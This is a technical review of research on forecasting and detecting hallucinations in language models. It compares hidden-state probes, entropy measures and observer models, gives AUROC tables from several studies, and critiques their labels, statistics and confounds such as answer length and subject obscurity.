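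Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, extended forecasts to 15 kinds of task, including translation and summarization. They trained a small neural network on Llama-2-7B's hidden state at the last token of the request. Its forecasts averaged 84% accuracy, with 74% for dialogue, 77% for translation and 96% for converting numbers. When they asked Llama-2-7B whether it could respond accurately, its answer was nearly always yes.

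The labels probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. An answer counted as sound if a language-inference model classified it as supported by the reference or source text and two other automatic scores were both above their medians. It counted as hallucinated if all three measures gave the opposite results. Answers with mixed results, which are likely to be the hardest to predict, had no label. The forecasts also transferred poorly between tasks. A network trained on question answering was 65% accurate on translation, and one trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering.

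### Reading the first token and the whole prompt

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, report that a classifier can predict whether an answer will be correct with about 75% accuracy from the hidden state of the first output token. This is slightly later than position zero, because the model has already chosen a token, but most of the answer is still to come. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These are their results on trivia, using the best layer for each model:

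| Model | Accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome | Accuracy from the hidden state | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.699 | 0.759 | 0.647 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.631 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.621 | 0.702 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.616 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.565 | 0.749 | 0.735 |

Prediction accuracy is highest for Gemma, but AUROC is lowest. Gemma answers most of the questions correctly, so a classifier that always predicts a correct answer is right 73.5% of the time. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemma for a confidence score before it answered, the AUROC was 0.742, compared with 0.616 from its hidden state. For the two Qwen models, the hidden state was clearly a better predictor than the confidence score.

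Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, made forecasts at position zero itself and used the hidden states of every prompt token. Their "attention probe" is a trained classifier that borrows the arithmetic of attention. It doesn't read the language model's own attention weights. Training on labelled answers produces a query vector $q$, and the probe uses it to form a weighted average of the hidden states $h_j$ at one layer:

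$$\hat h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}.$$

A logistic regression then uses the average to estimate the chance of a wrong answer. A large weight on a word means that its hidden state helps the classifier, not that the language model used that word to produce its answer.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev also changed the labels. The usual method labels each question 0 or 1 based on the model's single most probable answer. They instead sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that were wrong as the label, so seven wrong answers give a label of 0.7. This "soft target" suits position zero because the outcome is still uncertain at that point.

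They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each question came with a passage, and an answer counted as wrong if it didn't match the reference answer. Averaged over the five models, the AUROCs were:

| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: length of question and passage | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Before: asking the model | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
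| Before: linear probe | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Before: attention probe, ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Before: attention probe, soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| After the answer: entropy | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| After: attention probe, soft targets | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On Natural Questions, waiting for the answer barely improves predictions on average. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forecast made before the answer scores higher (0.815) than the prediction made after it (0.773). The gap between early and late predictions is larger on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The forecasts may be good partly because a probe can learn signs that a passage contains a clear answer, so these results don't show how well the method would work on questions a model answers from memory.

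The attention probe's large lead over the linear probe also needs some caution. The linear probe takes an unweighted average over all prompt tokens in the last layer, so a long passage could dilute a signal concentrated in a few words. The comparison doesn't include a probe that reads only the last prompt token, which is the kind most other forecasting studies use.

The benefit of soft targets is less certain on HotpotQA than the averages suggest. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B each have the same AUROC with both kinds of labels, to two decimal places of a percentage point, which would be a surprising coincidence for probes trained on different labels. Soft targets made forecasts worse on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, where the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.74 to 0.57.

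Results varied widely with the type of answer. On yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, attention probes with ordinary labels had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 before the answer began. On RAGTruth, a collection of longer answers based on supplied documents, they scored between 0.56 and 0.67. They did no better when they read the finished RAGTruth answers, scoring between 0.56 and 0.65.

### Position zero compared with later positions

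If the signal is strongest at position zero, there is little reason for a probe to wait. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured how it changes over the first few tokens. They had seven models answer 500 trivia questions and trained separate linear probes for position zero and for each of the next four positions. They also scored each finished answer by its output confidence, which combines the probabilities the model gave its own tokens and adjusts for length. The AUROCs were:

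| Model | Probe at position zero | Probe at position four | Output confidence, finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.752 |

In three of the seven models, the probe does better at position zero than at position four. Roy and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two positions in two of the seven, Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.012) and Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.038). These p-values don't show whether a forecast at position zero beats guessing.

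With seven models, one or two low p-values can also occur by chance. The paper states that the result for Pythia-1.4B survives the Holm-Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests. But with seven tests, that correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Neither result survives, because neither p-value is that low.

The best probe at any of the five positions scored 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.726 for Pythia-1.4B, both higher than at position zero. The signal may have peaked after the first word or two, unless the best scores and the position-zero scores come from different layers.

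Once the model has answered, output confidence is a better guide than the position-zero probe in all seven models, and better than the best probe at any position in the five largest. Its lead over the best probe is 0.081 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B. (The paper's text gives larger gaps, which don't match the scores it lists.) Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by steering the models along the probe's direction, but this failed. They conclude that a probe's main advantage is that it can give a warning before the answer begins.

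First-token probabilities, like a probe's output, are available at position zero, because the model computes them before choosing its first token. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* used them as a signal. On trivia, they gave an AUROC of 0.71 for OpenLLaMA 13B, the same as self-attention, and 0.60 for Falcon 40B, compared with 0.71 for self-attention. A fair test of a position-zero probe should therefore include them as a baseline.

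### Hard questions and the model's own state

A forecast could work without detecting anything specific to the model. Questions about obscure people are hard for most models, and a classifier could learn to recognize such questions from their wording. Such a forecast could still be useful, but it might be possible without looking inside the model.

One test by Ji and colleagues suggests that most of their forecast didn't require access to the model that would write the answer. They used the hidden states of Mistral-7B to forecast whether Llama-2-7B would hallucinate. Accuracy on question answering was 81.0%, compared with 82.6% using Llama's own hidden states. For summarization it was 85.4% compared with 89.0%, and for translation 73.1% compared with 76.9%. Both models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may have similar gaps in their knowledge.

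Prompt length can also help predict whether an answer will be correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance. To control for length, the study fitted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state to prompt length and kept only the part that length couldn't account for. This removes the linear effect of length but not the effects of other prompt features, such as topic.

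*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses a broader set of controls. It compares probes at position zero with four classifiers that don't use the hidden state. One uses the words of the question, and the others use features such as its length, any year it mentions, its subject area and its expected difficulty. The study counts only the accuracy that the hidden state adds to the best of these.

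Kazei also wrote a new set of 784 questions to keep a probe from scoring well just by recognizing recent events. This can happen when a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, because nearly all the model's correct answers are then about the past. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B names the wrong actor, although the answer (Rod Steiger) was probably in its training data.

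On this set, the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B added only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in predicting correct answers, which is within the variation between test splits. On the obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best classifier without access to the hidden state. But the hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from the question sets PopQA and TriviaQA.

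Llama's probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over a simple majority guess when Kazei moved it to another question set without retraining. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of their advantage. Kazei suggests the difference may come from Llama 3's training, which included a stage that produced refusals for questions the model would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The comparison doesn't establish this as the cause, because the models differ in many other ways.

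At position zero, the hidden state gave a clearer signal of whether Qwen and Gemma would decline to answer. Among questions that ended in either a refusal or a wrong answer, it added 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. If a probe is trained on a mixture of correct answers, errors and refusals, part of its score could therefore come from predicting refusals. Kazei checked this for Llama by excluding refusals from the evaluation, and the probe kept about 83% of its margin.

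### Forecasting steady errors

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested whether training helps a model predict such errors. They trained ten open models, each with adapters and a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were absent from the training set.

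Here accuracy means the probability a model gives to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compare it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whether or not the favoured option is correct. For $M$ options, consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each. The consistency is about 0.79. If the favoured option is correct, the accuracy is 0.94. If it's wrong, the accuracy is only 0.02, but the consistency is still 0.79. A forecast that follows consistency can't tell these two cases apart.

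Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between forecast and accuracy was 0.73. On medical questions, however, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The forecasts were much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

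In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the arithmetic questions used for training and testing. When models trained on arithmetic forecast their accuracy in science or medicine, the forecasts again followed consistency. Across individual questions, too, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the forecast followed consistency.

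A model can learn from labels that it tends to fail at a certain kind of problem, and this helps with similar problems. On unfamiliar topics, a forecast mostly measures how firmly the model favours one answer. Semantic entropy provides much the same information by sampling several answers, so the main benefit of a forecast there is that it comes earlier and takes less computation. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case nothing inside it would reveal the error. Their experiments can't settle this because they cover only multiple-choice questions and fairly small models.

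### Forecasts when errors are rare

The models made many mistakes in most of these experiments. Falcon 40B got 94% of the birthplaces wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B missed over a third of Roy and colleagues' trivia questions. A forecast would be less reliable in a service where wrong answers are rare.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and hallucinates on 50 of them, and a forecast flags 80% of the hallucinations and 20% of the other answers. The forecast makes 40 correct flags and 190 false ones, so only about 17% of its flags are correct. If the model had hallucinated on 500 of the questions, the same forecast would have made 500 flags, and 400 of them would have been correct.

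Catching 80% of hallucinations with 20% false alarms would also be better than most of the forecasts above. That performance corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88 if the scores of hallucinated and sound answers follow bell curves of equal width. The table uses the same assumption to compare that AUROC with 0.78, the average for the best position-zero probe on SQuAD, and 0.63, the score for Qwen2.5-7B in Roy and colleagues' test. Each threshold is set to catch 40 of the 50 hallucinations.

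| AUROC | Sound answers flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 190 | 230 | 17% |
| 0.78 | about 380 | about 420 | 10% |
| 0.63 | about 610 | about 650 | 6% |

At 0.63, a flag means very little, because 5% of all answers are hallucinated anyway.

Whether 190 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does with a flag. If it refuses to answer, users lose 190 sound answers to avoid 40 hallucinations. If it searches for documents or passes the question to a stronger model, a false alarm adds only some delay and expense. The system would take this extra step for 230 questions instead of all 1,000, and ten hallucinations would still go unflagged.

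## Controlled re-tests of the detectors

A detector can score well by picking up on something that merely correlates with hallucination, such as the length of an answer or the obscurity of its subject. Several research groups have re-tested detectors after removing such a clue, holding it constant, or measuring it separately.

### PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. It applied all 22 to Llama-3.3-70B. It also applied a handful of them to eleven other models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using two of the datasets.

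In four of the datasets, the model reads ready-made answers, and according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. The hallucinated answers in HaluEval, a popular dataset of this type, come mostly from ChatGPT, which was instructed to produce them (*HaluEval*, 2023). An answer written to be wrong may differ in wording from a correct one in ways that a model's spontaneous errors do not.

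To measure how much the wording reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a control that has no access to any model:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. The cosine is 1 for texts with the same mix of words and 0 for texts with no words in common. On HaluEval, this control has an AUROC of 0.98. If a detector scores within 0.05 of the control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute its score to wording.

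They also built a detector of their own, called DRIFT. It averages the answer's hidden states at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way up the network, and feeds the differences between those layers to a logistic regression. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
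| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI (trained on labels) | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaloScope (no labels) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares ten answers) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

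In the most telling re-test, DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model's own free answers replaced the ready-made ones. The detector and the dataset were the same, so most of the original score depended on the ready-made answers. Their wording may not explain the whole drop, since errors that a model makes by itself may also be subtler than errors ChatGPT wrote on request.

The variance method's AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA is far enough below 0.5 to be informative. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the false answers in this dataset are popular myths, which the model produces with little variation. If low variance counted as the warning sign, the AUROC would be 0.73. Variance can therefore be high when the model lacks knowledge and low when it repeats a firm misconception.

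The text-only control's score of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it appears. As printed, the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it can't rank one answer above the other. If the control instead compares each answer with the reference, a high score is unsurprising, because the control has access to the correct answer and a detector in use would not. Most detectors also don't seem to exploit the wording. SAPLMA, the last-token probe from Azaria and Mitchell, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, and DRIFT scored 0.53 on the legal questions, where the control scored 0.89.

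Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists 0.78 for the variance method and 0.39 for another method, PRISM. A diagram shows the control at about 0.50 on HaluBench, while the table lists 0.77. A separate table of checks lists 0.89 for DRIFT on MedHallu, but the main table lists 0.55.

The conflict over HaluBench matters most because Hussain and Kantarcioglu use that dataset to show that supervised probes still work on freely written answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA both average 0.88 on it across the twelve models. But if the control really scores 0.77, the labels depend a good deal on wording. HaluBench also overlaps with HaluEval, one of six parts of the benchmark for which Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* reports results. The overlap may explain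 why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.725 on HaluBench, its best result on any dataset it hadn't trained on. The 0.91 therefore shows that trained probes beat most other methods on HaluBench, but it is weaker evidence that they detect spontaneous errors.

PARALLAX also says nothing directly about attention maps, because the 22 methods include no detector of that kind, such as Lookback Lens.

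### A model that only reads the answer

RAGTruth is better suited to testing for spontaneous errors. It contains nearly 18,000 answers that various models wrote from supplied documents, and people marked the hallucinated words by hand (*RAGTruth*, 2024). Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that their trained probes did no better than guessing on it, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors of this type. Five months later, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reported AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the same dataset.

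Their detector never looks inside the model that wrote the answer. A separate model, the "observer", reads the documents, the question and the finished answer, and generates nothing. The detector averages the observer's hidden states over the tokens of the answer at a middle layer, reduces this average to 512 numbers and passes them to a logistic regression. Rathmayr and colleagues trained it on 15,090 labelled answers and tested it on 2,700 others, using four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The details of the design made a large difference:

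| What the detector reads | Answers used | AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | 5,000 | 0.522–0.524 |
| Second-to-last token of the answer | 5,000 | 0.632–0.703 |
| Average over the answer, final layer | 5,000 | 0.668–0.736 |
| Average over the answer, selected middle layer | 5,000 | 0.733–0.803 |
| The same average, all dimensions | 15,090 | 0.786–0.851 |
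| The same average, reduced to 512 numbers | 15,090 | 0.879–0.894 |

The first four rows come from cross-validation on training answers and the last two from the test set, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. The reduction to 512 numbers prevents memorization. Without it, the detector for the 14-billion-parameter observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers and 0.80 on new ones. A stronger penalty on large weights, chosen by cross-validation, prevented memorization equally well.

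This probably explains much of the disagreement with PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400 RAGTruth answers for training, and DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each one, so it could easily memorize them. SAPLMA reads a single token. The test set had only 100 answers, few enough that guessing will often give an AUROC anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. The studies also differ in their models, layers and numerical precision, so nobody can attribute the gap to one cause. But Rathmayr and colleagues' result shows that RAGTruth's hallucinations do leave some usable signal in hidden states.

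The two studies may differ less than their descriptions suggest in which models wrote the answers and which read them. RAGTruth's human labels apply to answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models, none of which is among PARALLAX's twelve models. Unless Hussain and Kantarcioglu collected new labels, Llama-3.3-70B was also reading other models' answers.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had already trained a probe on a model that reads other models' text, an approach Rathmayr and colleagues believed was new. The probe's F1 on news summaries was 0.97 to 0.99. But GPT-4.1 was instructed to write both the faithful and the hallucinated continuations, so those scores may have the same weakness as scores on HaluEval.

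### What a reader's hidden states can reveal

Rathmayr and colleagues didn't run their probe on the hidden states of the models that wrote the answers, so their results can't show how much worse a detector performs without those states. The published scores they cite allow only a rough comparison. On answers by Llama-2-13B, ReDeEP, which uses that model's internals, scored 0.824, and the observer probe scored 0.916. But the probe was trained on thousands of RAGTruth labels, which ReDeEP's score doesn't use.

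An observer model's hidden states depend only on the text it reads, not on what happened inside the writer model as it generated the answer. The probe must therefore be detecting something like a mismatch between the answer and the documents, or wording that tends to accompany one. That is enough to predict contextual hallucinations, because the evidence against the answer is in the documents, but it doesn't explain why the writer made the mistake.

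The same doubt applies to probes that read a model's hidden states after it has finished its answer. They may detect the model's reaction to a false statement rather than its cause. That would fit the finding by Obeso and colleagues that their probes performed only slightly worse on another model's answers.

A good text classifier can get much of the signal without a large observer. LettuceDetect, a fine-tuned network with 396 million parameters that marks unsupported words, had an AUROC of 0.864 on the same 2,700 answers. Averaging its scores with those of the best observer probe raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the two catch partly different errors. Asking the observers themselves worked much less well. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each one whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. They tried only one prompt, and a better one might have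 narrowed this gap.

Reading has a practical advantage, since one probe can check answers from closed models such as GPT-4. To test whether the probe needed training examples from each model that wrote answers, Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six models out of the training data at a time. Based on their controls, this lowered the probe's score by no more than about 0.02. However, all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make different kinds of errors.

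### Answer length and faulty labels

A re-test is only as good as its labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common way of producing them, a measure called ROUGE-L that compares an answer with a reference. It finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words in that series and $R$ the share of the reference's words, the score is

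$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Researchers often count an answer as hallucinated if $F$ is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One of the answer's six words matches, so $P$ is 1/6, $R$ is 1 and $F$ is about 0.29. The answer is correct but is labelled as hallucinated. "It is Canberra" would score 0.5 and be labelled as correct.

ROUGE-L therefore tends to label long answers "hallucinated" whether or not they are true. In the study's data, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold. Three people checked 200 answers by Mistral-7B, a sample chosen to include many cases where ROUGE-L and a language-model judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled as hallucinated. Both figures are lower than they would be on ordinary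 answers because of how the sample was chosen.

The study then scored existing detectors with both sets of labels. These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge's labels | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral-7B, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
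| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |

Eigenscore and eRank measure how spread out a model's hidden states are. Both look better than semantic entropy when tested with ROUGE-L labels, but worse with the judge's labels. The study reports that the perplexity detector's score on Mistral drops by 45.9%, but this figure divides the loss by the new score. The loss is about 31% of the original score.

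Answer length explains much of the change. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so faulty labels that also correlate with length would make it look better. The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length remains a useful clue even with better labels, because wrong answers tend to be longer. With the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled Mistral answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across three datasets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, variation in length between samples scored 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. These small differences suggest that semantic entropy adds little to what a user could learn from answer length.

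These detectors need no training on labelled answers, so the results may not carry over to trained probes. Rathmayr and colleagues checked their trained probe for the same problem and found that length accounted for very little of its performance. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on RAGTruth. When they sorted the answers into ten groups by length and compared only answers within a group, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

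### Misleading associations in the training data

Some hallucinations come from patterns that are real but unreliable. Many people whose surnames end in "kov" were born in Russia, so a model may confidently say that someone with such a name was born there when they were born elsewhere. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors can catch such errors.

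The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small language models on biographies of half of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. At $\rho = 0$, surnames were unrelated to attributes, while at $\rho = 0.9$ an attribute could nearly always be predicted from the surname.

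The detectors included perplexity, an attention score and a linear probe on the hidden states. Some did well at $\rho = 0$, but their AUROCs fell sharply as $\rho$ rose. The same happened when Wang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented biographies. Only the strength of the association changed between runs, so the drop in AUROC is good evidence that the association itself makes errors harder to detect.

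For example, suppose nine in ten people called Petrov in the training data were born in Moscow. When a user asks where an unfamiliar Petrov was born, the model can put about 90% of its probability on Moscow, as it might for someone whose biography it remembers. This guess lacks the spread over many cities that would normally reveal it.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified learning problem in which every example has a label of +1 or −1. In one region the labels follow a pattern 99% of the time, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In another region the labels are random and average 0. A model that generalizes well learns these averages, so on new examples it outputs values close to 0.98 in the patterned region and close to 0 in the random one. A detector that flags outputs near zero will catch the random guesses but miss the 1% of outputs in the patterned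 region that are wrong. A model that only memorized its examples would avoid this problem, but its outputs on new examples would be useless. The proof covers detectors based on confidence and doesn't extend to hidden-state probes.

For existing models, Wang and colleagues had to estimate the strength of an association from Wikipedia. For the names in each SimpleQA question and in the model's answer, they divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as the ratio rose, and in the group with the highest ratios, most were barely better than guessing. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also gave more confident and more consistent answers to questions with higher ratios.

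This part of the study is less conclusive than the experiment with invented people. The ratio is high for both true and misleading associations, and questions in the top group may differ from the others in ways unrelated to association.

### Wrong answers recalled in the same way as right ones

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* studies the same problem by looking inside the model. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is probably drawing on a strong link between Obama and Chicago. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may not be drawing on any information about her.

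To separate the two cases, the study blocked attention from the words that name the person and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. It called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. It then trained and tested detectors on each group separately, always against correct answers:

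| Signal | LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated errors | Mistral-7B, associated errors | Mistral-7B, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
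| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All the numbers are AUROCs. The attention signal follows Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who found that models attend more strongly to a player's name when they give the right birth year. In this experiment, LLaMA attended to the subject about as strongly when it made associated errors as when it was correct. Strong attention was a sign that the model was recalling something about the subject, whether or not that answered the question.

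This result is partly due to the labelling method. The study defines associated errors by their dependence on attention from the subject, so they are bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. Hidden states provide a more independent test. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. At layer 25, the last token's hidden states overlapped for these two groups, while unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

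The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the high scores. Monthly Wikipedia page views for the subject, which require no access to the model, detected LLaMA's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best internal signal. A probe that seems to detect ignorance could therefore be largely detecting obscure names.

The overlap also makes it harder to train a model to refuse questions it would get wrong. After LLaMA was trained to refuse 1,000 questions where it made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. The same training on associated errors led it to refuse only 33% of new questions with associated errors.

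### Subject matter and style

A score that works well within one subject can fail when a detector has to cover several subjects. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* tested three scores that need no training. The hidden score measures the volume that an answer's hidden states span, matrix entropy measures how evenly those states spread over directions, and the attention score is the diagonal score from LLM-Check.

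Llama 3.1 8B read ready-made answers to multiplication problems, questions about the year of an event, and word-counting tasks. The researchers changed one property of the answers at a time. They made the number wrong, replaced the question with an unrelated one, repeated the answer with conflicting numbers or cut the answer off early. The AUROCs were:

| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
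|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects together | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated question, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Conflicting repetitions, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut off early, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

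The scores respond more strongly to irrelevance and broken structure than to a wrong fact. An alarm set for high hidden scores would miss nearly all of the conflicting repetitions, where the AUROC was 0.03. Adding "probably" or "maybe" to a correct answer also changed the scores, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69, although the fact was the same. These figures are generous because each comes from the best-performing of the model's 32 layers.

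Combining the subjects lowers the AUROC because each has its own typical range of scores. Suppose a correct history answer scores 1 and a wrong one 2, while a correct multiplication scores 5 and a wrong one 6. Within each subject, the AUROC is 1. When the subjects are combined, the wrong history answer ranks below the correct multiplication, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

The researchers improved detection for numerical answers by changing the number by small amounts, such as −2 or +5, and measuring how far the original score stood out from the scores of the altered versions. With all subjects pooled, the AUROC for the smallest errors rose from 0.55–0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. For ordinary text, a system would first have to locate the claim and generate plausible alternatives to it.

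A detector can also score higher when the test mixes answers from different models. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its test answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8%. A detector can raise its score by recognizing which answers resemble Mistral's, even if it can't tell Mistral's good answers from its bad ones. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe scored 0.894 on answers from all six models together, but averaged 0.857 when tested on each model separately.

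### Which hallucinations remain detectable

The best evidence is for detecting contextual hallucinations in finished answers, when the detector has access to the source and to thousands of labelled examples of similar work. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.858 to 0.880 on answers to questions and on text written from structured data, and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. They also worked on question answering in HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943. The probes weren't trained on HaluEval, so they couldn't have learned its quirks of wording. But they scored only 0.643 to 0.704 on HaluEval's summaries, even though their training data included summaries.

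A probe can also rank a strong model's answers fairly well but still flag hallucinations unreliably. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's answers. But on the two OpenAI models, which hallucinated in about a tenth of their answers, its F1 at the default threshold was only about 0.40.

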